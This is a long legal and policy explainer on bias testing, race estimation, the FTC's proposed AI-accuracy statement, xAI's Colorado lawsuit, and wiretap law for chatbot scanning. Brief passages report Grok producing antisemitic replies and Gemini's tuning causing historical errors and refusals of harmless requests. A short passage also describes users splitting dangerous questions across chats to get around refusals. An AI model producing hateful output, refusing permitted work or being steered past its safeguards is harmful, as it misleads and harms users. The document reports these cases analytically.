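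Any other lender can ask applicants for this data as part of a "self-test" of its compliance. It must tell them that answering is optional, that it wants the information to monitor compliance with the Equal Credit Opportunity Act, and that federal law prohibits it from discriminating based on their answer or their refusal to give one. American lenders can therefore lawfully collect the data in some cases.

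Employers have more freedom because Title VII contains no equivalent ban. Many invite applicants to state their race and sex on a separate, voluntary form. Federal law does not forbid this, although some states restrict such questions. However, the Americans with Disabilities Act generally bars employers from asking about disability before they make a job offer.

### The privilege for self-tests

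A lender that surveys its borrowers may worry about producing evidence against itself. Congress responded with the U.S. Code's *§ 1691c–1. Incentives for self-testing and self-correction*, which makes the results of a qualifying self-test privileged, so neither a government agency nor an applicant can obtain or use them to prove a violation of the Act. The statute leaves the CFPB to define "self-test."

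The CFPB's *§ 1002.15 Incentives for self-testing and self-correction* defines a self-test narrowly. The lender must run the test voluntarily and specifically to check its compliance with the Act, and the test must produce information that the lender could not derive from its existing loan files. Sending fictitious applicants to a branch qualifies, and surveying real applicants can too. If the results show that a violation is more likely than not, the lender must take corrective action to keep the privilege. It loses the privilege if it publishes any of the results or uses them in its own defence. The privilege does not apply to a lawsuit brought only under state law.

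Much ordinary model testing falls outside this definition. If the bank runs its model on last year's files and compares the outcomes, that is a statistical analysis of existing records, which the regulation expressly excludes. Submitting invented applications that differ only in the applicant's name would be more likely to qualify.

The removal of the effects test from Regulation B in July 2026 made it unclear whether a survey meant to find unequal effects still qualifies as a self-test. A self-test must check compliance with the Act, and the CFPB now reads the Act as not covering neutral practices with unequal effects. The amendments kept the ban on asking, so if the survey does not qualify, the lender would lose its permission to ask as well as the privilege. The lender could reply that a large gap is often the first sign of a proxy chosen to disadvantage a group, which the Act still prohibits.

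The bureau expects lenders to save money by testing their models less for disparate impact. It also acknowledges that lenders remain liable under the Fair Housing Act and state laws. The federal credit statute gives lenders no privilege for testing their compliance with state law.

### Estimating race from a surname and an address

Lenders and regulators usually estimate race instead of asking about it. The standard method is Bayesian Improved Surname Geocoding (BISG), which combines census data on surnames with census data on neighbourhoods. Xin, Hooker and Huang (2026), in *How Proxy Race Distorts Regression-Based Fairness Audits*, give the formula, which amounts to

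P(race | surname, place) ∝ P(race | surname) × P(place | race).

Here is how it works for one applicant, with invented numbers and only two groups:

1. Half the people in the country with the applicant's surname are Black and half are white.
2. The applicant's neighbourhood has 1,000 Black and 3,000 white residents, in a country with 40 million Black and 200 million white people. It is therefore home to 25 of every million Black people and 15 of every million white people.
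3. Multiplying gives 0.5 × 25 = 12.5 for Black and 0.5 × 15 = 7.5 for white.
4. The probability that the applicant is Black is 12.5 / (12.5 + 7.5), or 62.5%.

The address raises the probability that the applicant is Black, even though three-quarters of the neighbours are white. This is because the surname figure already reflects each group's share of the national population, and Black people make up a larger share of this neighbourhood than of the country.

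The formula assumes that among people of the same race, surname and address are unrelated. This is false when relatives share a surname and live near each other. *An improved BISG for inferring race from surname and geolocation* (Greengard and Gelman, 2023) found that the method's errors for subgroups of Florida voters ran consistently in one direction, so adding up more people does not cancel them out. *Privacy-Preserving Race/Ethnicity Estimation for Algorithmic Bias Measurement in the U.S.* (2024) reports that the method also works less well for younger people.

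An auditor must then decide how to use the 62.5% probability. *Estimating Racial Disparities When Race is Not Observed* (2023) describes two common choices. Thresholding labels the applicant Black and treats the label as fact. Weighting counts the applicant as 62.5% Black and 37.5% white.

The choice between assigning each person their single most likely race and averaging the probabilities makes a large difference. *ℓBISG* (Chasalow, Dasanaike and Imai, 2026) compared the results of both methods with the race that Florida voters had reported. Assigning the most likely race overstated the white share of the electorate by 5.8 percentage points and understated the Black share by 2.2. Averaging the probabilities understated the white share by 1.4 points and the Black share by 0.8.

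### How the errors distort an audit

Suppose a lender approves 80% of white applicants and 60% of Black applicants, a ratio of 0.75. An auditor labels everyone by surname and address. A quarter of the people labelled Black are in fact white, and a tenth of those labelled white are in fact Black. The auditor will then measure these approval rates:

- labelled Black: 0.75 × 60% + 0.25 × 80% = 65%
- labelled white: 0.9 × 80% + 0.1 × 60% = 78%

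The gap has shrunk from 20 points to 13, and the ratio has risen to 0.83. If the auditor borrowed the four-fifths guideline from employment law, the lender would now meet it.

Chasalow and colleagues prove that this shrinkage is systematic. Within any one area, the gap shrinks by a percentage equal to the sum of the two error rates, here 35%, even if every underlying probability is correct. They assume that among people of the same race in the same place, a person's name is unrelated to the outcome.

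Real audits can also overstate the gap. An audit may label a white applicant Black because they live in a poor, mostly Black neighbourhood. If that applicant is refused because of low income, the audit counts this as a refusal of a Black applicant. Xin and colleagues cite two mortgage studies that found overestimates of this kind, and later work that found underestimates. They then linked North Carolina voters' own statements of race to car insurance premiums by postcode, and found that using estimated race could shrink or inflate a disparity. *Observing Context Improves Disparity Estimation when Race is Unobserved (2024)* also reports that the method's mistakes are strongly correlated with race.

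*Estimating Racial Disparities When Race is Not Observed* offers a method that corrects the bias, but it assumes that a person's surname does not affect the outcome once race, location and other recorded facts are taken into account. That assumption would fail for a recruiter who reacts to the name itself. Estimated race is probably good enough to reveal a large gap among many thousands of people. It is poor evidence for whether a ratio is 0.78 or 0.82, so a company that relies on it may clear a biased model.

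Such estimates can still have large legal consequences. In 2013 the car lender Ally agreed to pay $98 million after regulators used them to allege that it had overcharged minority borrowers. When a lender tests itself, an analysis based on estimates is also probably not privileged, unlike a survey, because the names and addresses come from its loan files.

### Europe's prohibition and its new exception

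Article 9 of the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's main privacy law, prohibits processing data that reveal racial or ethnic origin, religion, health, sexual orientation and several other traits, unless an exception applies. Sex and age are not on the list. A European employer therefore needs only an ordinary legal basis to check whether its hiring model disadvantages women, but it needs an exception to check for racial bias.

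Estimating race does not avoid the prohibition. In 2022 the EU's Court of Justice ruled that Article 9 covers data that reveal a sensitive trait indirectly. The case was about publishing the names of officials' partners, which could disclose the officials' sexual orientation. It would be hard to argue that the ruling does not also cover racial probabilities calculated from surnames.

One exception is explicit consent, but people must give it freely, and a job applicant may feel unable to refuse. Another covers processing for a substantial public interest under a specific law. Article 10(5) of the AI Act, passed in 2024, was such a law for bias testing, but it covered only providers of high-risk systems, such as those used in hiring and credit scoring.

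The EU has since replaced that provision. The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), known as the Digital Omnibus on AI, deleted Article 10(5) and moved its conditions into a new Article 4a. The change has been in force since 27 July 2026. The exception now extends to deployers of high-risk systems and to providers and deployers of all other AI systems and models. It requires all of the following:

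- Other data, including synthetic or anonymised data, would not do the job effectively.
- The company limits reuse of the data and protects them with state-of-the-art security, including pseudonymisation, which replaces names with codes.
- Only authorised people have access, and the company documents that access.
- No other party receives the data or gains access to them.
- The company deletes the data once it has corrected the bias or the retention period ends, whichever comes first.
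- Its records explain why it strictly needed sensitive data and why other data would not have sufficed.

The European Commission wanted to loosen the test so that processing would only have to be "necessary". In January 2026, EU data protection authorities recommended keeping the requirement that processing be strictly necessary, according to National Law Review. Lewis Silkin's *The Digital Omnibus on AI enters into force today* (2026) reports that lawmakers restored the stricter wording.

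The EU thus allows companies to collect the data in some forms, and far more companies can now do so. The conditions suit a single correction better than continuous monitoring. A company that updates its model every month may have to delete the data after one correction and collect them again to check the next version. The extension to other systems also does not require companies to look for bias, so a company that would rather not know can still choose not to test.

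Britain's rule is simpler. The Data Protection Act 2018 permits the processing of data on ethnicity, religion, health and sexual orientation to monitor equality of opportunity or treatment, as long as nobody uses the data to make decisions about a particular person. Individuals can object in writing. Testing a model for bias fits this provision well, but it is less certain that retraining the model on the same data does.

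### What companies do without the data

McKane Andrus and colleagues interviewed 38 people who worked on or near algorithmic fairness for *What We Can't Measure, We Can't Understand* (2021). Some had no access to any personal data, while the law required others to collect demographic data. In *Improving Fairness in Machine Learning Systems* (2019), Kenneth Holstein and colleagues interviewed 35 practitioners and surveyed 267. Teams without individual records wanted tools that could work with coarser data, such as the make-up of a neighbourhood or school.

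The most direct solution is a voluntary survey, in which people describe themselves and know why the company is asking. But those who answer may differ from those who don't. Customers who distrust the company may be both the least willing to answer and the most likely to have been treated badly.

A company can also have an outsider hold or create the data. Airbnb gave a contractor guests' first names and profile photos, without their booking records, and asked it to record what race a host would probably perceive. In 2022 Airbnb reported that guests perceived as Black succeeded in 91.4% of their booking attempts, compared with 94.1% for guests perceived as white. Perceived race may be a better measure than self-described race for studying discrimination by hosts, since hosts react to what they see. In Europe, Article 4a bans other parties from accessing the data, and it is unclear whether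 a contractor acting on the company's instructions counts as another party.

Encrypted computation is designed to produce the totals without letting anybody see an individual answer. Suppose a customer's answer is 1 for Black and 0 for anything else. Software splits each answer into two random-looking numbers that add up to it, such as 731 and −730 for a 1, and sends them to separate institutions. To count the Black customers whom the fraud model wrongly blocked, each institution adds up its numbers for all those wrongly blocked, and they combine only the two sums. In 2022 Meta announced a version of this for Instagram that splits survey answers among outside institutions. LinkedIn's method combines surname-and-address estimates, a small survey and encrypted computation.

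These techniques require somebody to collect or infer the trait, so they still need a legal basis. A total that covers very few people can also reveal someone's trait. Designers add random noise to the totals to prevent this, which makes the figures least reliable for the smallest groups.

### The case against keeping such records

*AI Regulation Has Its Own Alignment Problem* (Guha, Lawrence and colleagues, 2024) criticises proposals that promise to fix bias, privacy and every other problem with AI at once, because many of these goals conflict. Testing for bias can conflict with privacy because it requires sensitive data, which governments have badly misused in the past. During the Second World War, German occupiers used Dutch population registers, which recorded religion, to find Jews for deportation, and the US Census Bureau supplied data that helped the government round up Japanese Americans.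 In both cases, people had no reason to expect this use when they gave their details.

More recently, the Dutch tax authority kept records of dual nationality that it no longer needed and used applicants' nationality in a system that scored childcare benefit claims for risk. The country's privacy regulator fined it €2.75 million in 2021. Rules on deletion and reuse like those in Article 4a target this kind of misuse, though a later government could repeal them while the records still exist.

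Refusing to collect sensitive data protects people less than it used to. Chasalow and colleagues show that where no official table links names to groups, lists of names typical of each group are enough to estimate membership, and a language model can generate those lists. They tested the method on Lebanese voters' religious sects. An auditor could use it to look for discrimination in a country that publishes no such table, and anyone who has people's names could use it to sort them by sect without asking.

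## Can adjusting a chatbot's answers for fairness be unlawful?

A general chatbot writes stories, answers questions about crime figures and draws pictures of doctors. Its answers can treat groups unequally, even though they usually don't affect anyone's job or loan. For example, when asked for a story about a surgeon and a nurse, a model trained on ordinary text will tend to make the surgeon a man and the nurse a woman. Many developers correct for this. Discrimination law has little bearing on that correction, because the story involves no real job applicant. But in July 2026 the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), the main US consumer protection agency, proposed treating some of these corrections as deception of the user.

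### How developers change answers about groups

One method is fine-tuning, or training a finished model further on a smaller set of chosen examples. People compare pairs of answers, and training pushes the model towards the kind they prefer. If their guidelines favour stories in which the surgeon's sex varies, the model will learn to vary it. Training changes millions of numbers that nobody can read directly, and it may affect requests that nobody considered when writing the guidelines.

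A provider can also use a system instruction, which is text it places before every conversation and that users do not normally see. Rewriting this text takes minutes and can have large effects. In July 2025 xAI, Elon Musk's AI company, publicised an update telling its chatbot Grok to "not shy away from making claims which are politically incorrect". Shortly afterwards Grok produced many antisemitic replies, some praising Hitler, according to KUNC's *Elon Musk's xAI sues Colorado over AI consumer protection law* (2026).

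The third method edits the user's request before it reaches the model. For example, software turns "a picture of a surgeon" into "a picture of a South Asian woman who is a surgeon". In July 2022, OpenAI announced a technique for its image generator DALL-E 2 that made pictures of people more varied when a request did not specify race or sex.

Such a correction can go wrong, as it did with Google's Gemini chatbot, which began generating pictures of people in February 2024. Users who asked for a German soldier in 1943 received pictures of Black and Asian people in Nazi-era uniforms, and requests for America's founders produced similar errors. Google switched the feature off within weeks. It explained that it had tuned the system to show a range of people because users all over the world might ask for a football player, but had failed to account for requests where a range was plainly wrong. The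 tuning had also made the model refuse some harmless requests.

### What the FTC has proposed

The FTC's proposal originated in Executive Order 14365, which President Trump signed in December 2025 to clear away state regulation of AI. A president cannot repeal a state statute, so the order gave tasks to federal agencies. It told the FTC to explain within 90 days when the federal ban on deception overrides state laws that "require alterations to the truthful outputs of AI models". The agency missed the March deadline by almost four months (Moriarty, 2026, *The FTC Statement on AI Bias Lacks Conviction*).

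The resulting draft, the FTC's *Policy Statement Concerning the Suppression of Accuracy in Artificial Intelligence Systems* (2026), argues that AI companies have told consumers, explicitly or implicitly, that their systems try to give the best possible answer to a request, so consumers expect answers free of hidden aims. A company that secretly trains its model towards some other aim defeats that expectation and may violate section 5 of the FTC Act, which prohibits "unfair or deceptive" business practices. The FTC's example is a company that distorts answers to factual questions to correct what it sees as "historical injustices". *US FTC says AI bias safeguards may run afoul of consumer law* (Rozen and Godoy, 2026) reports that the theory could also apply to companies that train chatbots to avoid responses that discriminate against particular groups.

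According to Arnold & Porter's *FTC's Proposed Policy Statement on AI Accuracy* (2026), the draft does not treat ordinary hallucinations, false answers caused by the technology's limitations, as deceptive in themselves. A company can also avoid liability by disclosing its aims, if the disclosure is prominent and persistent enough to change what users expect. A sentence buried in the terms of service would probably not be enough.

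The proposed policy statement is not binding, and a final version would not be either. The Federal Register lists it as a proposal with no effective date. The commission voted 2–0 to publish it and took comments until 31 July 2026 (FTC, 2026). A policy statement only tells companies how an agency reads a statute. To penalise anyone, the FTC would have to bring a case and prove a violation, and the courts no longer defer to an agency's reading of the law. Sayyed (2026), who ran the FTC's policy planning office from 2018 to 2021, adds in *Comment of Bilal Sayyed on the Federal Trade Commission’s Proposed Policy Statement* that a binding duty for the whole industry would require a formal rulemaking with hearings and a record of evidence.

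The proposal may still deter developers. Only the FTC can sue under section 5, but most states have similar consumer laws. Many of these laws allow private suits and direct courts to consider the FTC's interpretations.

### Three adjustments and the test for deception

Under the test the FTC set out in 1983, a representation, omission or practice must be likely to mislead a consumer acting reasonably in the circumstances to count as deceptive. It must also be material, meaning that it is likely to affect what the consumer buys or does. A good motive, such as a developer's wish to be fair, is no defence.

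Suppose a user asks how many women sat in the US Senate in 1900, and the developer has trained the model to answer "a handful" because the true answer, none, seems discouraging. If the company advertises accurate answers, all three elements of deception are probably present: the answer is false, a reasonable user would believe it, and accuracy is central to the product. The FTC cites a figure that users accept AI answers unchecked more than 90% of the time. This adjustment is probably illegal without a clear disclosure, but banning it would hardly limit developers, since fairness rarely requires a false number.

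It is much less certain that anyone secretly distorts a chatbot's answers. Sayyed points out that the FTC's main evidence is one news report about an Anthropic employee's remarks. Google's pictures of soldiers are a better example, though they don't fit neatly into the FTC's scheme. Google intended the variety but not the historical errors, so the pictures resulted partly from deliberate steering and partly from malfunction.

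A recruiter pastes ten CVs into a chatbot and asks for the five best qualified. The developer finds that the model ranks the same CV lower when the applicant's name sounds Black, and fine-tunes it until the name makes no difference. The ranking now follows the recruiter's request more closely, because a name has no bearing on qualifications, so it would be odd to call the change a loss of accuracy. National Consumer Law Center's *Proposed Policy Would Create Confusion and Reduce Compliance with Antidiscrimination Laws* raises this objection to the FTC's whole proposed policy, accusing the agency of falsely claiming that any attempt to address bias makes a system less accurate.

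A hidden rule that two of the five must be women would be different, because the recruiter asked for the best qualified and received something else. The recruiter would certainly care, since using the list could break employment law. If the company had said that the model ranks people on the user's criteria, the FTC would have a plausible case. Many adjustments fall between these two cases. For example, a developer might train the model to give less weight to gaps in employment, which the recruiter never mentioned. The law is unclear here because "best qualified" has no single correct answer, so it is hard to say that the new ranking is less accurate than the old one.

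**A changed tone.** A developer trains a model to describe ethnic groups respectfully when it summarises a debate about immigration, without changing any fact in the summary. A court could not find the change in tone true or false. Sayyed notes that subjective claims and correctly stated opinions are generally not deceptive under the 1983 test. In its draft, the FTC accepts that users may expect a chatbot to balance "succinctness, clarity, relevance, accuracy and other objectives" (quoted in Zweifel-Keegan, *A view from DC*). Section 5 forbids this adjustment only if the company has promised not to make it, for instance by selling the model as "unfiltered".

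All three cases depend on what the company told its customers, and the FTC's theory is weakest on this point. The agency infers one promise for the whole industry from slogans such as "Meet your thinking partner". Sayyed calls these slogans puffery, the legal term for vague boasting that nobody takes literally. When an advertisement does not make an implied claim reasonably clear, Sayyed says, the agency needs surveys or other evidence that consumers understood it that way. The International Center for Law & Economics examined what the major providers tell their users and concluded that the FTC may have no viable basis for a case. Moriarty cites the agency's own decision in *International Harvester* (1984) as a precedent against the theory. The commission refused in that case to treat pure silence about a product's danger as deceptive, because doing so would have expanded the idea of deception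 "virtually without limits".

Measuring distortion also requires an undistorted answer for comparison. A model without fine-tuning only continues text, and may follow a question with more questions, so developers have to choose what a good answer looks like before they have a usable chatbot. For this reason, ZwillGen's *Truth Isn't a Factory Setting* (2026) argues that the FTC misunderstands how companies build these systems. This objection is persuasive for advice or tone, but much weaker for facts such as the number of women in the Senate, which can be checked against the historical record.

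The FTC's illustrations all concern left-leaning aims such as "equity", but section 5 isn't limited to those aims. KUNC cites a *New York Times* report that Musk has repeatedly intervened to adjust Grok for users who want more right-wing content. If undisclosed steering is deceptive, those adjustments would need disclosure too. Sayyed makes the same point about safety. The draft exempts limits imposed for cybersecurity and refusals to produce legally unprotected content, but refusing a request for a hidden safety reason steers the user away from their objective just as much as shaping an answer to serve a hidden fairness aim.

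The supposed conflict with state law is mostly avoidable. The FTC fears that a developer facing state liability for discriminatory results will quietly alter its model's answers and so deceive its users. But the developer can obey state law and tell its users about the change, as Moriarty and Sayyed both conclude. The remaining difficulty is practical. Arnold & Porter observe that it is unclear whether a general notice that the model is designed to comply with anti-discrimination law would be enough. Companies that customise someone else's model may also not know everything they would have to disclose.

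Deception law can also penalise a developer that does too little about bias. In January 2025 the FTC finalised an order against IntelliVision, which had advertised its facial recognition software as free of racial and gender bias without the evidence to support that claim.

### A condition for selling to the government

An earlier order, Executive Order 14319 of July 2025, *Preventing Woke AI in the Federal Government*, deals with similar adjustments differently. One of its examples is an AI model that changed the race or sex of popes and America's founders. The order sets two principles for language models that federal agencies buy. Under "truth-seeking", a model should give accurate answers to factual questions and acknowledge uncertainty. Under "ideological neutrality", developers should not intentionally build partisan or ideological judgements into a model's answers unless the user asks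 for them or can readily see them.

In December 2025, the White House budget office issued guidance telling agencies to write these principles into their contracts. Agencies must ask vendors for basic documents, such as a summary of how the model works and its acceptable use policy, and give users a way to report answers that break the principles. The order lets a vendor meet the neutrality principle by disclosing its system instructions or other documentation, and does not require it to hand over the model. If a vendor breaks the terms and does not fix the problem, the agency can end the contract and charge the vendor for removing the model.

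This is a contract condition, so a company that sells nothing to the federal government can ignore it, and a federal vendor can build a separate version for its government customers. Separate versions cost money, so some vendors may apply the government's terms to the chatbot everyone else uses. The government has wide freedom to choose what it buys, but less freedom to use a contract to control what a company says elsewhere. The Supreme Court applied that limit in 2013 when it struck down a rule requiring groups that received federal AIDS funding to adopt a policy opposing prostitution.

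### xAI's suit against Colorado

Colorado passed a broad AI law, SB 24-205, in 2024. It required developers and deployers to take reasonable care to prevent "algorithmic discrimination", including unintended disparate impact, with penalties of up to $20,000 per violation. It applied where an AI system was a substantial factor in decisions about matters such as jobs, housing, loans or health care. On 9 April 2026, before the law took effect, xAI sued the state in federal court.

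xAI's complaint makes four constitutional arguments, according to Baker Botts' *xAI Sues to Enjoin Colorado's AI Act Before June 30 Effective Date* (2026). The first is that the law would violate xAI's freedom of speech by compelling it to change Grok's training, fine-tuning, system instructions and outputs to suit Colorado's views. JURIST's *Colorado sued by xAI over supposed constitutional violations in new AI bill* reports xAI's supporting argument that developing a model is an "expressive act". If a court agreed, Colorado would have to satisfy strict scrutiny by showing that its law served a compelling interest through the least restrictive means. xAI also argues that key terms in the law, such as "historical discrimination", are too vague.

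The Justice Department intervened on 24 April with two equal-protection arguments, according to *DOJ Joins xAI in Lawsuit Challenging Colorado AI Act* by Cooper, Weaver and colleagues. The first is that companies can meet a duty to prevent unintended disparate impact only by paying attention to race and sex, so the duty forces them to discriminate. The second is that Colorado's law excused some forms of discrimination because the state approved of their purpose. Its definition of discrimination did not count the use of an AI system solely to widen a pool of applicants or customers in order to "increase diversity or redress historical discrimination".

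Colorado could answer that the equal protection clause restricts states, not companies, and that declining to punish something is not the same as requiring it. An employer that used the exception would still have had to obey Title VII. But the exception made liability depend partly on whether a company was pursuing diversity, and courts are suspicious of state laws that draw racial lines. The exception would be easier to attack than the duty, but the attack on the duty matters much more to developers. They would still have to prevent disparate impact if a court struck down only the exception, whereas a ruling that accepted the argument against the duty would put disparate-impact laws in every state in doubt. Scalia raised the same question about Title VII's disparate-impact rules in 2009, and the Supreme Court has not answered it.

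No court answered this question in this case either, because xAI, the Justice Department and Colorado's attorney general jointly requested a pause, which a magistrate judge granted on 27 April. The order protects companies from penalties for alleged violations up to 14 days after a ruling on xAI's planned injunction request, according to Bloomberg Government's *Colorado AI Bias Law Paused as Musk's xAI Seeks Injunction* (2026). xAI must file that request within 28 days after Colorado adopts final rules under the law or its replacement, National Law Review reports.

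On 14 May the governor signed a replacement, SB 26-189, which significantly scales back the 2024 law, according to McDermott's *Colorado AI law in flux* (2026). It removes many of the provisions that xAI challenged and may make some or all of the claims moot, according to EPIC's *Colorado Legislature Again Amends Landmark AI Law*. To continue, xAI would probably have to amend its complaint to target the new law, which would be harder to challenge because, as Moriarty describes it, it measures AI systems against existing federal and state civil rights laws. The FTC still objects that the new law could make developers liable for discriminatory results when customers use their products.

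### Is shaping a model's answers protected speech?

xAI's free-speech claim raises a question that goes well beyond Colorado. If a developer's choices about its model's answers are speech, the First Amendment limits any government that tries to dictate them, whether the government wants more correction for fairness or less.

The main precedent is *Moody v. NetChoice* (2024), about Texas and Florida laws that restricted how social media companies could remove or demote posts. The Supreme Court sent both cases back to lower courts without a final ruling, but a majority explained that a platform expresses itself when it selects and arranges other people's posts under its own standards. A government may not interfere with those choices merely to achieve what it considers a better balance of views. A similar argument can be made for chatbots. The ACLU (2026), a civil liberties group, argues that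 training a model sometimes involves editorial decisions, and cites OpenAI's Model Spec, a public document that sets out how the company wants its models to behave. EFF (2026), a digital rights group, objects that the FTC's proposal would let the agency decide which AI answers are accurate enough.

Two further rulings help this side. Techdirt's *The FTC's National Nanny Returns* (2026) relies on *Brown v. Entertainment Merchants Association* (2011), in which the Court protected video games even though a player helps determine what appears on screen. In March 2026, in *Chiles v. Salazar*, the Court treated Colorado's restrictions on what licensed counsellors may say in talk therapy as regulation of speech based on viewpoint, even though the state called its law a regulation of professional conduct.

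The most serious objection is that no person chooses what a chatbot says. A newspaper editor reads an article before printing it, but nobody at xAI reads Grok's answer before the user does, and the company may strongly disagree with it. In *Moody*, Justice Amy Coney Barrett asked whether a human being with First Amendment rights has made an expressive choice when a platform tells an AI tool to remove "hateful" posts and the tool decides which ones qualify. The majority did not address feeds that respond only to users' behaviour and apply no standards of the platform's own. In May 2025, in a case over a teenager's suicide, a federal judge in Florida declined to hold at that early stage that a chatbot's output was speech.

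This objection has less force against fairness adjustments than against chatbot output in general. A developer who writes an instruction to vary the surgeon's sex has made a choice about content. A human message is easier to see in that instruction than in the tendency to make surgeons men, which the model learned from its training data. So the deliberate corrections that the FTC finds most suspicious may have the best claim to constitutional protection.

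The First Amendment would still not protect everything a model does. An employer that refuses to hire women cannot defend itself by saying that it expressed the refusal in words, and a model that ranks applicants for that employer is helping to make the hiring decision. Colorado's 2024 law covered decisions like this, not conversation in general, so xAI's free-speech claim was weaker than its description of Grok suggests. The First Amendment also does not protect misleading commercial claims, and the FTC would probably say it is regulating what companies claim about their chatbots, not the chatbots' answers. A court could therefore hold that the instruction about surgeons is protected and still let the FTC act against a company that told its customers no such instruction existed.

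## May a provider scan what people say to its model?

Scanning is automated or human review of users' conversations with a model. It is aimed at the users, unlike the measures discussed so far, which change the model or its answers. Providers scan to find people who are planning violence, at risk of suicide, or trying to get around the model's refusals. The model can detect some of this itself, but it usually has access to only one conversation at a time. If someone spreads a question about nerve agents over twenty innocent-looking chats, only a system that reviews all of them together can detect it.

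People who object to scanning often call it wiretapping. Whether they are right depends on who runs the model, whom the user is talking to, and where.

### How scanning works

Scanning usually begins with a classifier, a program that scores each message for categories such as threats or self-harm. Suppose a provider handles 10 million conversations a day, of which 1,000 are dangerous, and its classifier catches 90% of the dangerous ones and wrongly flags 0.1% of the rest. Every day it flags 900 dangerous conversations and about 10,000 harmless ones, so about eleven out of twelve flags are mistakes. A stricter threshold would reduce the number of harmless conversations flagged, but the classifier would also miss more dangerous ones.

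The provider therefore needs a slower and better model, or a person, to do a second check before it acts. If a person does it, they will spend most of the day reading the private conversations of people who have done nothing wrong.

A provider's staff can learn a lot without reading individual conversations. In 2024 Anthropic described Clio, a system in which a model summarises each conversation without names or other identifying details. Software then groups similar summaries, and analysts see descriptions only of groups that include enough different people. Analysts might learn that people using hundreds of accounts want help with the same scam. The system cannot help one suicidal person unless the provider keeps a link back to the account, which removes much of the privacy protection. Providers also limit how long they keep conversations, and generally keep flagged ones longer.

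### A user who talks directly to the provider

The federal Wiretap Act makes it a crime to intercept other people's communications, and victims can claim $10,000 or more without proving any loss. Suppose a man asks a chatbot which poisons are hard to detect and mentions that his landlord lives alone. A classifier flags the message, and an employee reads the conversation. To show a violation, the man would have to establish four things:

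1. There was a communication of a kind the Act covers. The statutory definitions, as GovInfo reproduces them, include any transfer of writing, images or data, so a typed message qualifies.
2. The provider acquired its contents, meaning the substance of the message and not just when he sent it. Scanning does this.
3. The provider intercepted it. Courts generally require that the acquisition happen while the message is in transit. An employee who opens a stored conversation an hour later has not intercepted anything, but a classifier that runs as the message arrives might have.
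4. The provider acted intentionally. It did, since it installed the classifier on purpose.

A real-time classifier could therefore meet every element, so the provider needs an exception. Section 2511 of the U.S. Code (2023) allows a private person to intercept a communication if they are a party to it or if one party has consented in advance. The man sent his message to the provider's service and to no one else. A model cannot legally be a party, so the company that runs it is the obvious candidate for the other party.

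Knowing Machines' *P.M. v. OpenAI* describes a suit in which users claimed that OpenAI wiretapped what people typed into ChatGPT and into other companies' websites that used its models. The plaintiffs withdrew the case in 2023 before any ruling. The claim about ChatGPT looks weak, because OpenAI could hardly intercept messages addressed to it. The claim about the other websites is more plausible.

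Neither exception applies if the purpose of the interception is to commit a crime or a tort (a civil wrong such as invasion of privacy). Courts generally look for a crime or tort beyond the interception itself, and preventing a poisoning is neither. The limit matters more when a company uses conversations commercially. In *Couture v. OpenAI*, an advertising suit filed in May 2026, a user alleges that tracking code on ChatGPT's website sent the topics of people's conversations to Meta and Google, according to PPC Land's *OpenAI's ChatGPT secretly sent your queries to Meta and Google, lawsuit claims*.

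A provider that relies on its users' consent has to show that they had notice. In August 2026, OpenAI argued that a plaintiff had accepted terms and a privacy policy that mention disclosure to third parties (MediaPost, *OpenAI Pushes Judge To Throw Out Privacy Suit*, 2026). The same month, a federal judge in California found that Grok's sign-up and chat screens did not give reasonably conspicuous notice of xAI's terms (Law360, *XAI Can't Send Grok User's Privacy Suit To Texas, Judge Says*). That dispute was over where the user could sue, but a provider citing the same screens as proof of consent to scanning would face the same difficulty.

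Two ChatGPT users allege that OpenAI misled them about their privacy because "strangers" at outside companies review millions of conversations, according to Law360's *OpenAI Users Say 'Strangers' Review Millions Of Private Chats*. Under the federal Act, OpenAI could probably answer that it was a party to the conversations and consented to the contractors' work. That defense would not address the claim that OpenAI misled users, which depends on what it told them.

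Federal wiretap law does not forbid a provider from scanning conversations with its own users, mainly because of the party exception, which lets a party to a conversation intercept it. A clear notice to users protects the provider if a court reads that exception narrowly.

### A shop's chatbot run by another company

Suppose the same man complains to an online shoe shop through a chat window that an outside vendor runs. He thinks he is writing to the shop. But the vendor's model receives his message first, and the vendor's classifier checks it for threats against staff.

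Federal law is still fairly easy to satisfy, because the shop is a party to the conversation and its consent is enough. One court went further in *Lisota v. Heartland Dental*, a case described in *Recent GenAI Class Actions Build on Early Successes and Break New Ground* (Farley and Saladrigas, 2026). A patient sued over RingCentral, a phone service that transcribed and analysed calls to dental clinics. In January 2026 a federal judge in Illinois dismissed the claim under an exception for what communications providers do in the ordinary course of business, because the AI analysis was essential to the service RingCentral sold. Safety scanning may be less central to a shop's chatbot, though a vendor could reply that no shop would buy a chatbot without it.

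California's Invasion of Privacy Act is stricter. *Appellate Guidance Needed On California Chatbot Litigation* (Stiehl, Canter and Ferver, 2025) points out that the act dates from 1967 and was written for telephone wiretaps. Section 631(a) prohibits reading or trying to read a message in transit without the consent of everyone in the conversation. Squire Patton Boggs' *Extra Large PII-zza* (2025) notes that people can sue for at least $5,000 per violation without proving any loss. If each chat counts as one violation, a vendor that handled 100,000 chats could face a $500 million claim, which is a strong reason to settle.

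The California Act also doesn't treat a party to a conversation as eavesdropping on it, so the shop isn't directly liable, though it can be liable for helping the vendor. Courts disagree about whether the vendor counts as an outsider, and ZwillGen describes the two tests they use. Under the extension test, the vendor is the shop's tool, like a tape recorder, unless it uses the data for its own purposes. Under the capability test, the vendor is an outsider if it could use the data that way, even if it doesn't.

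The capability test comes from *Javier v. Assurance IQ*, which ended in 2023 with a ruling that the plaintiff had sued too late, according to National Law Review. The test became much more important for AI vendors in *Ambriz v. Google*, in which people who had phoned companies such as Verizon sued over Google's call-centre software. Judge Rita Lin dismissed the first complaint but applied the capability test to an amended one and allowed it to proceed in February 2025. According to FBT Gibbons' *CIPA Litigation and the Technological Capability to Violate California's Privacy Laws*, she reasoned in part that it would be wrong to read a requirement of use into the whole of section 631(a). A separate clause of the section already covers using what one has learned. Google argued unsuccessfully that it had not trained its model on the calls, according to Goodwin's *AI Voice Products Subject to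 California Invasion of Privacy Claims* (2025).

Two later rulings adopted the same test, though both complaints also alleged actual use and so might have survived under the extension test. In *Taylor v. ConverseNow Technologies, Inc* (2025), a woman ordered a Domino's pizza by phone, believing she was speaking to an employee when she was speaking to ConverseNow's software. She says the software recorded her card details and used customers' calls to improve the company's AI, according to Wilson Sonsini's *U.S. Federal Court Allows CIPA Class Action Against AI Customer Service Provider* (2025). In *Valencia v. Invoca*, decided in November 2025, the court found it sufficient that the vendor allegedly could use call data for itself and did.

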